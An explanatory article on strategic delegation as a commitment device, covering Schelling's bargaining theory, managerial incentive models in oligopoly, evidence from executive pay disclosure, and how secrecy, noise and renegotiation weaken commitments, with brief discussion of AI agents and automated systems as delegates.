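# Delegating decisions to AI systems as a strategic commitment device

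## What does it mean to hand over a decision as a commitment?

Strategic delegation means handing a decision to someone or something else to change how other people behave. The principal is the person, firm or state that hands over the decision, and the delegate is whoever or whatever receives it, such as a manager, a central banker, a negotiator or a piece of software. The delegation is strategic because the delegate has different incentives or fixed instructions, and so will act differently from the principal, and because the principal expects someone on the other side to notice and adjust.

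The idea owes most to the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) rests on the paradox that the "power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". His book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued as Schelling 1980) reprints the essay and adds a short passage on delegation. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, the game theorist Roger Myerson quotes two other founders of the field, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who credited Schelling's book with first pointing out how much depends on whether a player can make firm commitments.

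### A challenge and a reply

A small game shows the logic. A rival can stay out or challenge the principal, for example by crossing a border or entering a market. If the rival challenges, the principal either concedes or retaliates. Both players know the payoffs.

| What happens | Rival gets | Principal gets |
|---|---|---|
| The rival stays out | 0 | 0 |
| The rival challenges and the principal concedes | 5 | −5 |
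| The rival challenges and the principal retaliates | −10 | −20 |

Game theorists solve this game by backward induction, which means starting with the last decision and working back. Once the rival has challenged, the principal loses 5 if it concedes and 20 if it retaliates, so it concedes. The rival can predict this. It gains 5 from a challenge and nothing from staying out, so it challenges. It does so even if the principal has sworn to retaliate, because the oath doesn't change either side's payoffs.

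Now suppose the principal hands the reply to a machine that is sure to retaliate, shows the rival the machine, and gives up the ability to switch it off. The rival would lose 10 by challenging, so it stays out, both sides get 0, and the machine never has to retaliate. The principal is 5 better off than before because it gave up the option not to retaliate, which it would have wanted to use.

The machine has turned an empty threat into a credible one, meaning that the other side expects it to be carried out if tested. The principal has made a commitment, an arrangement that removes or penalises its own later choices. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) calls removing options "hard" commitment and changing incentives "soft" commitment. The machine without an off switch is a hard commitment. A contract under which the principal pays a fine if it ever concedes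 is a soft one. The principal then loses 5 plus the fine if it concedes and still loses 20 if it retaliates, so the fine has to be more than 15 to make retaliating the better choice. With a fine of 10, the principal would still concede, but would lose 15 instead of 5. Schelling also points out that a player whose penalty is too small has merely arranged a loss for himself.

Retaliation can deter a rival without being certain. If the machine retaliates with probability *p*, a challenge is worth 5(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 5 − 15*p*, to the rival, which is negative when *p* is above one third. A probability just above that would keep out a rival who knew the odds and cared only about the average result. If a challenge came anyway, the principal would lose about 10 on average, rather than the 20 it would lose if retaliation were certain.

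Schelling allows for players who make mistakes or misread each other, and anyone weighing a commitment has to count the chance that the other side ignores even a perfectly firm threat. With the machine that always retaliates, the principal loses 20 if it is challenged. Without any machine, it would have lost 5 for sure. The machine is therefore worth using only if the chance of a challenge in spite of it is below one in four. The figures are invented, but with any threat of this kind, the principal loses nothing if the threat works and loses more than it would have by giving in if the threat fails.

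### How a delegate binds its principal

Schelling describes two ways a bargaining agent can commit the party it acts for. The agent may have incentives of its own, or it may carry instructions that are visibly hard to change. Elsewhere in his book he describes a third way, which he calls relinquishing the initiative, where the principal starts something it can no longer stop.

First, a delegate can make a threat more credible by having different goals from the person it acts for. A motorist's threat to sue over an accident is not very credible, because a lawsuit would burden him too. His insurance company's threat is more credible, because the company has to maintain its reputation for future accidents. Schelling's other examples are the thugs whom extortionists send to collect and a military commander whose motives everybody knows. He adds that it can be rational to choose an irrational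 agent. In the challenge game, the right delegate would be someone who personally loses less by retaliating than by conceding, perhaps a general whose career would end if he retreated.

In his numerical example, a player who moves second would get a payoff of 1, because his opponent can foresee his reply and chooses accordingly. The player then irrevocably gives his move to a third party whose own stake in the outcome makes a different reply attractive. The opponent foresees this too and switches to the other move, so the player gets 5. Even if the third party's share of 2 comes out of his payoff, he keeps 3, compared with the 1 he could get by deciding for himself.

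A fixed rule can work as a commitment even when the agent and the person delegating have the same goals. In Schelling's example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, but a board of directors has authorised the buyer's agent to offer at most $16,000, and the board cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, she can only take $16,000 or keep the house. Instructions that forbid a negotiator to accept terms worse than a set limit are called a limited mandate. The strategy fails if the seller has already committed herself to a price of $19,000. The two commitments are then incompatible, and honouring both harms both sides because the house stays unsold.

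Schelling recommends that threats leave as little room as possible for judgment or discretion, because once a threat has failed, both sides will look for a reason not to carry it out. Several of his examples from the 1950s already rely on machines. A time lock on a bank vault makes it useless to threaten the staff, because they cannot open the door. Another example is a truck with a sign warning that the driver does not control the alarm.

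Software extends this to more complicated commitments. The retaliation machine is what Dafoe and colleagues would class as a unilateral conditional commitment: one party can set it up alone, and it acts only if the other side does something specified. The condition is needed for deterrence, because a machine that retaliated regardless would give the other side no reason to hold back. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that people find such commitments hard to construct, probably because doing so means binding oneself to a complicated pattern of behaviour. A program can follow such a pattern, and they expect increasingly capable algorithms to take on commitments that depend on the state of the world.

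The last way to commit is to start an action that is too fast or too final for anyone to recall. In May 1957, striking Japanese railway workers sat down on the tracks at more than 300 stations. Schelling proposes that an engine driver could respond by setting the throttle to slow, climbing down where everyone can see, and jumping off. While he is in the cab, the strikers know that he can stop the train more quickly than they can get out of its way. Once he jumps, they have what accident law calls the "last clear chance" to avoid the collision. They can beat him by locking themselves to the rails and throwing away the key, but only if he learns of it before he jumps. An automated system that acts within seconds can also leave its owner unable to intervene, without the owner taking a separate step to give up control.

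Binding oneself can also reassure others. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) model people who choose between an AI agent that can only cooperate and one that leaves them free to cheat. Some of these people would cooperate if they trusted the other side, but nobody can see anyone else's preferences. Choosing an agent that cannot cheat removes the doubt about whether its user will cooperate, but selfish people can also see the restriction and exploit it.

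### The two conditions

Everything so far holds only if the other side knows about the arrangement and the principal cannot easily undo it.

The first condition is observability, meaning that the other side can learn the delegate's incentives or instructions. If the principal installs the retaliation machine and tells no one, the rival still expects a human who will concede. It therefore challenges, the machine retaliates, and the principal loses 20. A hidden commitment is worse here than none. Deterrence depends on what the rival believes, so a fake machine would deter as well as a real one for as long as the rival thought it was real. But Schelling observes that a true claim is usually easier to prove than a false one, so the surest way to persuade a seller that you will not pay more than $16,000 is to make it true.

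A commitment is harder to prove with software than with a locked vault. Ao and Wu point to the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard under which AI agents present a card listing details such as their provider, version and capabilities. The card identifies the system to a counterparty but does not certify what the system will refuse to do.

The second condition concerns renegotiation, a later change to the delegate's contract or instructions, possibly in secret. Schelling imagines a buyer who bets a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000 for the house. The seller can undo this commitment by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. The third party gains by accepting, since it collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000. The challenge game has the same weakness. Once the rival has challenged, both players would be 15 better off if the machine were stopped,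 because the principal would lose 5 instead of 20 and the rival would gain 5 instead of losing 10. Both therefore want to stop it, and a rival who foresees that they will find a way to do so has no reason to stay out.

This is also why an override, a human's power to stop or change what an automated system is about to do, differs from a random fault. In Ao and Wu's model, a restriction that occasionally fails to bind can still persuade the other side if it fails rarely enough, and the calculation with *p* above works the same way. But a principal with a working off switch will press it every time, because it would always rather lose 5 than 20. A rival that knows about the switch therefore expects no retaliation.

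*Conditional Recall* (2025) lists two problems with commitments made in code, where each player shows the other its program before they interact. The other side may be unable to inspect all of the code, and the owner may be able to modify it after the inspection. A separate literature covers how much of a commitment's force survives when contracts are secret or open to revision.

### Automating for other reasons

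Most people who hand decisions to machines want the work done more cheaply, better or faster, and are not thinking about commitment. The ordinary theory of delegation deals with their case, and its advice is nearly the opposite of what commitment requires. As *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) summarises it, delegation saves the principal's attention and is efficient only if the delegate's preferences are close enough to the principal's own. The theory also assumes that the organisation can keep revising what the delegate may decide. In the challenge game, a delegate with exactly the principal's preferences is useless because it would concede too, and the principal has to give up the power to revise.

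An AI system adopted for its performance may also act as a commitment, even if that was not the reason for adopting it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) says that AI systems are taking over decisions because they can outperform people at them. It also reports experiments in which delegating to an autonomous agent seems to work as a commitment, since participants cannot change course in the middle of the game.

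*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a starker case. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile-defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. Its operators had one minute to override it and chose to trust it. The need for speed is enough to explain why a military would automate missile defence, without any bargaining motive. Still, for that minute the system in practice made the decision for its owner.

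Schelling warned that an observer can seldom tell whether someone is using a commitment tactic by calculation, by instinct or by accident. So the fact that a firm or an army has automated a decision is weak evidence that it meant to commit itself. Accidental commitment may also be worse than deliberate commitment. If nobody set out to send a signal, the rival may never have received one, and the system's owner then carries the risk of a rigid response without the deterrence that would justify it.

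### When the delegate acts every day

In the challenge game, the delegate never has to act if the commitment works. But firms in a market act all the time, and the effect of a tougher delegate depends on how rivals respond. Economists call choices strategic substitutes if a rival responds to a more aggressive move by holding back, and strategic complements if it responds by being more aggressive too.

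Quantities are usually strategic substitutes. If one of two copper mining companies digs more, the price falls, an extra tonne is worth less to the other company, and the other digs less. A company therefore gains from being the Stackelberg leader, the player who moves first, is seen to do so and can't take the move back. A company that can't move first can seek the same advantage by letting a manager who is known to care about volume set its output.

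Prices are usually strategic complements. When one of two petrol stations on the same road cuts its price, it normally pays the other to cut too. A delegate known for undercutting would start a price war, so a station's owner may do better with one that is visibly slow to cut.

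## Why would an owner hire a manager who does not maximise profit?

An owner with a few rivals may earn more profit by hiring a manager who chases sales, or one who holds them back, because rivals adjust to the manager they face. A monopolist has no rivals to influence, so one who wants profit should pay the manager only for profit. John Vickers formalised this argument in a 1985 article, and *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) and *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) extended it.

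All three models have two stages. First, each owner writes a contract for a manager. Then the managers, who know each other's contracts, choose how much to produce or what price to charge. The owners care only about profit, but they can also reward managers for output in Vickers's model, and for sales revenue in the models of Fershtman and Judd and of Sklivas. Much of the argument depends on the assumption that the contracts are public.

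### Two copper companies

Suppose two companies sell identical copper, and the profit on each unit is 60 minus their total output. If Company 1 produces *q*₁ and Company 2 produces *q*₂, Company 1 earns a profit of (60 − *q*₁ − *q*₂) × *q*₁. Its manager maximises this profit plus a bonus of *b*₁ for every unit sold.

In Fershtman and Judd's model, a manager gets a fixed salary plus a share of whatever the pay formula measures. The bonus for sales is a weight in that formula, not the amount of cash the owner pays. The owner sets the salary so that the manager expects to earn only what he could get elsewhere, which means rewarding sales adds nothing to the wage bill.

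Producing slightly more is worth 60 + *b*₁ − 2*q*₁ − *q*₂ per unit to Company 1's manager, who expands until this reaches zero. That gives a rule for his output:

*q*₁ = (60 + *b*₁ − *q*₂) / 2

Company 2's manager follows the same rule with the numbers swapped. For every extra unit one company produces, the other cuts back by half a unit, so the quantities are strategic substitutes. With no bonuses, each company produces 20 units at a profit of 20 per unit, for a total profit of 400.

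Now let only Company 1's owner offer a bonus, *b*. Solving the two managers' rules together gives outputs of 20 + 2*b*/3 for Company 1 and 20 − *b*/3 for Company 2, and the margin on each unit falls to 20 − *b*/3. Company 1's profit is then

(20 − *b*/3)(20 + 2*b*/3) = 400 + 20*b*/3 − 2*b*²/9

which is highest when *b* is 15. Company 1 produces 30 units and Company 2 produces 15. They earn 450 and 225.

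Company 2's owner can do the same. If both owners offer bonuses, the best bonus for Company 1 is 15 − *b*₂/4, and the best one for Company 2 is 15 − *b*₁/4. Both conditions hold when each bonus is 12. The companies then produce 24 units each and earn 288 each.

| Profits of Company 1 and Company 2 | Company 2 pays for profit only | Company 2 adds a sales bonus |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 pays for profit only** | 400 and 400 | 225 and 450 |
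| **Company 1 adds a sales bonus** | 450 and 225 | 288 and 288 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each owner earns more by adding the bonus, whatever the other does, but when both add it, both earn less than if neither had. Copper buyers gain because total output rises from 40 to 48 and the margin falls from 20 to 12. Fershtman and Judd find that if the companies' costs differ, the bonuses also improve efficiency by shifting production towards the lower-cost producer.

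Fershtman and Judd's own contracts reward a mix of profit and revenue, which leads the manager to ignore part of the cost. A bonus of 12 per unit has the same effect as ignoring 12 of the unit cost. If copper costs 30 a unit to produce, the owner gets this result by weighting profit at 60% and revenue at 40%. If copper costs less than 12 a unit, the owner has to penalise the manager for profit, which the model allows.

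The bonus matters less in a crowded market because no single company can make the others cut output by much. With *n* identical companies in this example, each owner's best bonus is 60(*n* − 1)/(*n*² + 1). It is 12 for two or three companies and about 5.3 for ten, and it approaches zero as more companies enter.

Delegation doesn't always leave both owners worse off. In *Our product is unique*, Buchen, Hartmann and Palermo (2021) study two firms whose products differ in quality. If the products are close substitutes and the quality gap is large enough, the better firm earns more when both delegate than when neither does. Neither owner needs a special contract, because each can hire a manager who sincerely believes that the firm's product has fewer close substitutes than it really has, as long as the rival knows about this bias.

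### Why the bonus works like moving first

If Company 1 could move first and commit to an output, it would expect Company 2 to respond by producing (60 − *q*₁)/2. Company 1 would then earn (30 − *q*₁/2) × *q*₁, which is highest at 30 units. Company 2 would produce 15, and the profits would be 450 and 225. So when only one owner delegates, that owner earns exactly as much as a Stackelberg leader, even though the two managers choose at the same time. Scrimitore (2010) credits Vickers with this result in *Managerial Incentives and Stackelberg Equilibria in Oligopoly*.

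The two cases match because both let Company 1 pick its favourite point on Company 2's response rule. A leader does this by producing first, while an owner does it by choosing how much her manager will want to produce, which Company 2's manager takes into account.

Once Company 2 has settled on 15 units, Company 1's owner would prefer to produce 22.5 units rather than 30, because that would maximise profit, at about 506. A manager paid for profit would choose 22.5, and Company 2, expecting this, would never have settled on 15. The bonus is useful because it makes the manager unwilling to cut back when the owner would like him to.

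Scrimitore finds that the match holds only if the market has a single delegating firm and a single leader, so it breaks down when both owners delegate. Two companies that committed to fixed outputs at the same moment would each be back at 20 units and a profit of 400, whereas two owners who commit through bonuses each end up at 24 units and 288. A company can't gain by expanding to make its rival cut back if the rival's output is fixed. But a manager with a bonus still cuts back when his rival expands, which tempts the other owner to raise her own manager's bonus.

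Fershtman and Judd recognised a problem with their theory. If nothing about the market is uncertain, each owner could order her manager to produce 20 units regardless, and neither could do better by switching to a bonus. They concede that owners would probably prefer that outcome. But they argue that owners sign contracts before they know demand or costs, and so want a manager who can adjust to conditions. This flexibility is useful to the owner, but a rival can exploit it.

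### Petrol stations and the reversal

When firms compete on price, the same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion. Suppose two petrol stations sell slightly different things to slightly different customers. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be their prices above cost, and let Station 1 sell 60 − *p*₁ + *p*₂/2 units. If both managers maximise profit, each charges 40 above cost, sells 40 units and earns 1,600.

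Station 1's owner now wants a softer manager, so she deducts a charge *t* in his pay formula for each unit he sells. His best price becomes (60 + *t* + *p*₂/2)/2. When one station raises its price by 4, the other raises its own by 1, so the prices are strategic complements. If only one owner delegates, her best charge is about 5.4. Her manager then raises the price to 42.9, and the other station raises its price to 40.7. If both owners delegate, both prices rise to 43.6.

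| Profits of Station 1 and Station 2 | Station 2 pays for profit only | Station 2 penalises sales |
|---|---|---|
| **Station 1 pays for profit only** | 1,600 and 1,600 | 1,658 and 1,607 |
| **Station 1 penalises sales** | 1,607 and 1,658 | 1,666 and 1,666 |

An owner still gains by delegating, whatever the other owner does, but now both owners end up better off and motorists pay higher prices. If only one owner delegates, she gains 7 and her rival gains 58. Scrimitore describes the same pattern in price competition more generally, where a firm that doesn't delegate has the advantage over one that does, much as a firm that moves second can undercut the first mover's price. According to Sklivas, delegation brings quantity competition closer to perfect competition and price competition closer to collusion.

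Fershtman and Judd suspect that their theory is more relevant to price competition, because the copper owners would escape the bonuses if they could, while the petrol owners have no wish to.

If only one owner delegates, that owner always wants the rival to hold back, by digging less copper or charging more for petrol. When both owners delegate, both copper companies become more aggressive, while both petrol stations become less aggressive. To predict how rivals will respond to an aggressive manager, we therefore need to know whether choices in that market are substitutes or complements.

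If Station 1's owner copied the copper company and gave her manager a bonus of 5.4 per unit instead of a charge, her profit would fall from 1,600 to about 1,579 and her rival's to about 1,543. Fershtman and Judd also consider a market where one firm sets its price and the other has to fix its quantity. The price-setter's owner wants an aggressive manager, because the other firm will respond by cutting its output, while the quantity-setter's owner may want a soft one.

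### Paying managers for how their rivals do

Owners can also tie a manager's pay to the rival's profit. *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (Miller and Pazgal, 2001) models a manager who maximises his own firm's profit plus some multiple of the rival's, where the owner chooses the multiple. The manager gains when the rival's profit falls if the multiple is negative, and when it rises if the multiple is positive.

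For the petrol stations, the best multiple is plus one third, and both stations charge 45. If the same stations competed by fixing quantities and letting prices adjust, they would charge 48 without delegation. With delegation, the best multiple would be minus one fifth, and the price would again be 45. Delegation makes price competition softer and quantity competition harsher, so that both give the same result.

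Price competition and quantity competition normally differ because of what a manager expects his rival to hold fixed. A price cut wins many customers from a rival that holds its price, but fewer from one that holds its quantity, because that rival's price falls too. A contract can offset this difference only if it gives the owner enough control over the manager's behaviour. The simpler bonuses and charges per unit don't quite offset it, and lead to 43.6 when the stations set prices and 44.2 when they set quantities.

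A sales bonus changes how much a manager wants to produce, but basing his pay partly on the rival's profit also changes how strongly he reacts to the rival's output. In the copper market, a manager with a sales bonus still cuts half a unit for each extra unit the other company produces. If both owners instead deduct a third of the rival's profit, each manager cuts only a third of a unit. Each owner therefore gains less from making its manager more aggressive, and the companies produce 22.5 units and earn 337.5 each, compared with 288 under sales bonuses. *On the collusive nature of managerial contracts based on comparative performance* (Delbono and Lambertini, 2020) derives the payoff formulas behind these figures. The owners still face a prisoner's dilemma, though a milder one, because each would earn 400 if both managers maximised profit.

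Ritz (2005), in *Strategic incentives for market share*, argues that economists have largely neglected this second use of a contract, making a manager harder for rivals to manipulate. He also finds that owners do better when they pay managers for market share than for revenue or output, though owners still don't escape the dilemma.

When companies compete on price with identical products and don't delegate, the price falls to cost and nobody makes a profit. Paying managers for sales doesn't help. But in Delbono and Lambertini's model, contracts that reward each manager for the rival's profit would give the two copper companies a profit of 337.5 each. The owners would achieve part of what a cartel does without agreeing on a price. Delbono and Lambertini want competition authorities to look out for such contracts, and Fershtman and Judd had left them out of their own model partly because they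 might be illegal.

### Do real managers' contracts look like this?

Some owners appear to reward managers for more than profit. Ritz read the 2004 reports to shareholders of General Motors, Ford, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch, and all four listed market share among the things that determined executives' pay. General Motors' pay committee described its targets as "very aggressive". In June 2005 the company was giving buyers an average discount of $7,032 per vehicle, compared with $4,022 at Toyota, and several carmakers were making little or no operating profit. The copper owners' dilemma would look like this in practice. But Ritz calls the evidence selective, and it doesn't show that the four companies pay for market share in order to influence rivals. None of them paid for profit relative to rivals, which the theory would also have favoured.

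Evidence from larger samples was mixed at first. Aggarwal and Samwick (1999), in *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation*, found that American executives' pay rose with their rivals' performance as well as their own, and that rivals' performance carried more relative weight in more competitive industries. This is what owners should want under price competition. According to Delbono and Lambertini, though, the data show the same positive link in industries such as chemicals and machinery, where capacity limits matter and the theory predicts a negative one. They also say that Aggarwal and Samwick made an error in analysing quantity competition. Delbono and Lambertini suspect collusion, but pay could also rise with rivals' results because good years improve results across an industry.

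The most convincing test comes from a change in American disclosure rules. From 2006, the Securities and Exchange Commission required listed firms to explain in detail which measures determined their top executives' pay. Bloomfield's *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay* (2018) followed 866 firms from 2002 to 2009. The rule made contracts more visible to rivals but gave owners no obvious new reason to worry about lazy managers. If firms use pay to influence rivals, large firms in industries where choices are strategic substitutes should have started tying executives' pay to revenue once the rule applied.

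In industries where firms' choices are strategic substitutes, roughly 15% of firms had tied some of the chief executive's pay to revenue before the disclosure rule, and about another 10% started to in their first year under it. Over 15% of firms with above-median market shares made this change, compared with under 7% of the rest. Bloomfield found nothing similar in industries where choices are strategic complements. Firms that adopted revenue-based pay spent about 5% more on production, and their rivals seem to have noticed. Where choices were substitutes, a one-standard-deviation rise in rivals' use of such pay went with a 2.6% fall in a firm's own production costs, but only after the rule took effect. In the published version, *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment* (2021), Bloomfield adds that the shift to revenue-based pay came with higher production spending and lower margins,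 which is what mutual delegation should produce.

The weak point is how Bloomfield sorts industries, because it is notoriously hard to tell from accounting data whether rivals' choices are substitutes or complements. He used three methods, two of which were uncorrelated with each other, and got similar results from each. He admits that he can't entirely rule out some other trend that affected large firms in these industries at the same time. Such a trend would have to be unusual, because he found no matching change in the use of earnings or cash-flow targets, or in how much of executives' pay was at risk.

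Even if Bloomfield is right, strategic delegation explains only a modest part of how firms pay managers. Fershtman and Judd's model implies that owners with a few visible rivals should almost never reward profit alone. But after the rule, about three quarters of firms in the relevant industries still didn't tie their chief executives' pay to revenue.

Owners also have more ordinary reasons to pay managers for revenue. In *Compensation Disclosures and Strategic Commitment* (2021), a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Bloomfield describes moral hazard as the dominant explanation of pay. On this view, managers would rather take it easy or enjoy perks at the firm's expense, so the owner looks for the measure that best separates useful work from the rest. If costs vary for reasons the manager can't control, paying him for revenue spares him that risk. Bloomfield,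 Gipper and colleagues (2020) find that most bonus plans use measures that leave out some costs, and they link the choice of measure to when the benefits of those costs appear in the accounts. A firm that spends heavily now on sales it will make later might not want to punish its manager for this year's lower profit. None of these reasons depends on a rival observing the manager's pay, and a firm could have all of them along with the strategic one.

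A manager's contract can also affect rivals even when the owner chose it for other reasons. Many firms pay their chief executives according to how the firm's shares perform against those of a group of peers. Bloomfield, Heinle and Timmermans, in *Relative Performance Evaluation and Strategic Peer-Harming Disclosures*, find that such firms routinely publish information that lowers their peers' share prices, sometimes naming the peers they hurt. They mostly target the peers whose losses would benefit the chief executive most.

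## Does delegation work if the rival cannot see the instructions, or if they can be changed?

When only one copper owner gave her manager a sales bonus, she earned 450 instead of 400, because the rival saw the bonus and cut its output from 20 units to 15. Suppose the rival can't see the contract and can only rely on what the owner says about it. If it believes her and produces 15 units, she earns the most, 506.25, by privately telling her manager to ignore the bonus and produce 22.5 units instead of 30.

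The rival can work this out too. If it expects 22.5 units from her company, it will produce 18.75 rather than 15. Against 18.75 she would want to produce about 20.6, the rival's best answer to that is about 19.7, and so on. The adjustments stop only when each company produces 20 units, because then neither wants to change its output. Both earn 400, the same as they would have without the announcement.

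When both copper owners delegate, secrecy helps them. With public bonuses, each company produced 24 units and earned 288. If the contracts are secret, either owner can drop her bonus, cut output to 18 and earn 324 while the rival still produces 24. Both owners see this, so both drop their bonuses and each company's profit returns to 400.

A private promise to go easy on a rival is as hard to believe as a private promise to be aggressive, so secrecy hurts the petrol stations. Their public charges on sales raised both prices to 43.6 above cost and both profits to 1,666. But an owner who secretly cancelled the charge while the other station held its price would charge 40.9 above cost and earn about 1,674. Once both owners reason this way, prices fall back to 40 above cost and profits to 1,600.

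### When a secret contract still commits

Katz (1991) generalized this reasoning in *Game-Playing Agents*. He studies Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. He finds that secret contracts cannot serve as commitments in these equilibria if two conditions hold. The first is that everyone knows there is a contract that solves the ordinary problems between a principal and an agent, such as getting the agent to work hard. The second is that the principal and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort.

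Katz adds that these conditions usually don't hold. An owner may then include terms purely to motivate her manager or share risk with him, and those terms can commit him as a side effect. The rival doesn't need to see the contract if it can work out which terms the owner would want for these reasons.

Suppose the first copper company's costs swing for reasons its manager can't control, and he would want a higher salary if his pay depended on profit alone. The owner pays him partly for revenue instead, which happens to work like a bonus of 6 per unit. A rival that understands the industry expects her company to produce 24 units and produces 18 itself, so she earns 432 before salaries. If she secretly switched to paying for profit alone, her manager would produce 21 units, raising that to 441. But if the switch adds more than 9 to his salary, she will keep the contract, and the rival is right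 to expect 24 units.

It is unclear how often rivals make such inferences. In Bloomfield's study, some American firms already tied pay to revenue before the 2006 disclosure rule, but rivals held back only after the rule took effect. This suggests that rivals needed to see the contracts.

### Threats that nobody tests

Katz's argument is weaker when the players move one after the other. Koçkesen and Ok also point out in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (2002) that outsiders can often see that someone has hired a delegate, even if they can't see the contract.

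In one example, a proposer makes either a low offer, which gives him $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which gives him $1 and her $5. If she rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who plays for herself will take $1 over nothing, so the proposer makes the low offer. She would like to hire a tough agent, whose contract pays only if the agent rejects a low offer or accepts a high one. If the proposer could read that contract, he would make the high offer.

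If the proposer sees only that he is facing an agent, he has to consider that the agent may be weak, meaning that the agent's contract pays for accepting any offer. A high offer gives the proposer $1 for sure, while a low one gives him $5 if the agent is weak and nothing if the agent is tough. He therefore makes the high offer only if he thinks the agent has at least a four in five chance of being tough.

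Koçkesen and Ok argue that the proposer should expect the agent to refuse low offers, because agents cost money. If he expected a weak agent, he would offer $1, and the responder would have paid for an agent who got her no more than she could have got alone. He should therefore conclude that she hired the agent to get more. Inferring a player's intentions from her earlier choices is called forward induction. Koçkesen and Ok extend the result to a broad class of games in which one side can delegate, provided that the agent is cheap enough and the contract can't be renegotiated.

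Secrecy matters less here than in the copper market. The copper manager acts every day, so his owner profits as soon as she secretly changes his orders. The tough agent, however, has nothing to reject if the proposer makes the high offer, so the responder gains nothing by secretly making him weak. The retaliation machine likewise doesn't have to act if the rival stays out. A rival that can see the machine but not its program will stay out if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above one third.

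But secretly making the agent weak is never worse for the responder than making him tough, and it is better if a low offer arrives, because a weak agent would get her $1 (less his fee) and a tough one would get her nothing. Koçkesen and Ok acknowledge that delegation fails as an equilibrium if the players repeatedly discard strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. It survives this test if there is any chance that the proposer sees the contract.

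Real proposers may not reason this way. In the experiment reported in *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001), responders who delegated unobserved got a smaller share because proposers expected the delegate to be more willing to accept a tough offer.

*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) also describes situations in which unseen delegation benefits a principal who could have played the game herself. Whether she benefits depends on how likely the other side is to observe the delegation, whether the game can be repeated, and whether she gives the delegate incentives or, as with many AI systems, instructions.

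Later work found that secret contracts can support a very wide range of outcomes. In sequential games, according to *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2008), they can support any Nash equilibrium that gives each principal more than the lowest payoff the other side could force on her. In the bargaining game, these equilibria include both the high offer and the low one. The theory therefore shows that a secret commitment can work, but not that it will, and much depends on what the other side believes.

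Principals have an obvious reason to lie about delegation to influence what their rivals believe. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) reports an experiment in which a proposer could let a third party decide how to divide money, and could send the responder a message about whether they had done so. The responder couldn't check whether the message was true. A significant number of proposers made the decision themselves and claimed to have delegated it.

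### What if the rival sees the move imperfectly?

A contract that the rival sees but sometimes misreads falls between a public contract and a secret one. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the leader loses the advantage of moving first if the follower observes its move with even slight noise.

*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) uses a small game to show why. The payoffs, in German marks, resemble those of the copper market.

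| Leader's and follower's payoffs | Follower holds back | Follower produces more |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader expands** | 4.80 and 2.40 | 1.60 and 0.80 |
| **Leader does not expand** | 6.40 and 3.20 | 3.20 and 4.80 |

If the follower always sees the leader's choice, she holds back when he expands and produces more when he doesn't. The leader gets 4.80 by expanding and 3.20 otherwise, so he expands.

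Now suppose that one report in a hundred is wrong, and that everyone expects the leader to expand. If the follower receives a report that he hasn't, she should assume the report is wrong and hold back anyway. But if she ignores the reports, the leader does better by not expanding, which gets him 6.40, so the expectation that he will expand can't hold. If each player must choose one definite plan, the only equilibrium is for the leader not to expand and the follower to produce more regardless of the report.

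Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on ruling out mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with set probabilities. If players can use them and the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium close to the one in which the leader keeps his advantage.

In Huck and Müller's version with 1% noise, the leader expands 99% of the time. A report that he hasn't expanded is then just as likely to be true as false, so the follower cannot ignore it, and she responds by producing more about half the time. This risk is just enough to make the leader willing to expand. He earns 4.78 on average. With 10% noise he would still earn 4.60, far more than the 3.20 without commitment.

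Huck and Müller tested the two predictions on students at Humboldt University in Berlin, with 20 pairs at each level of noise and a new opponent in each of five rounds. With 1% noise, 13 of the 20 leaders expanded in the first round and 19 in the last. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14, and in a separate session of ten rounds, 9 of 11 leaders were expanding by the end. Leaders learned that followers mostly believed the reports, and acted on it. Across the noisy games, followers responded to only 16 of the 212 reports that the leader had expanded by producing more.

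The students' choices supported van Damme and Hurkens's prediction, but only after practice. In the first round with 10% noise, most leaders didn't expand, roughly as Bagwell would predict. A state that faces a new automated threat may face it only once, with no chance to practice.

Other theorists have studied how generally the reply holds. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that, barring coincidences in the payoffs, a small amount of noise leaves at least one outcome of the noise-free game nearly unchanged. Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, finds an exception when the leader must buy an essential input from a supplier that sets the price.

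The follower may also have to spend something to see the leader's move. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, having to spend even a small amount leaves both players with the payoffs they would get if the follower couldn't look at all. If she is sure what she would see, she won't spend anything to look, and the leader then has no reason to keep his commitment. Commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, however, Pelosse (2024) studies contests where the follower can choose how much to spend on a more precise view of the leader's move, and finds an equilibrium in mixed strategies that fully preserves the value of commitment.

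Noise seems less damaging than secrecy, at least for players who have time to learn. But in Huck and Müller's experiment, a random draw of numbered chips from an urn determined which reports were false. An owner who can announce one contract and write another will do so when the lie benefits her.

### Tearing up the contract

A rival may understand the whole contract and still doubt that it will last. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* contrasts contracts with capital investment. A company that has built a large mine can't easily undo the investment, but the parties to a contract can cancel it whenever they would both gain.

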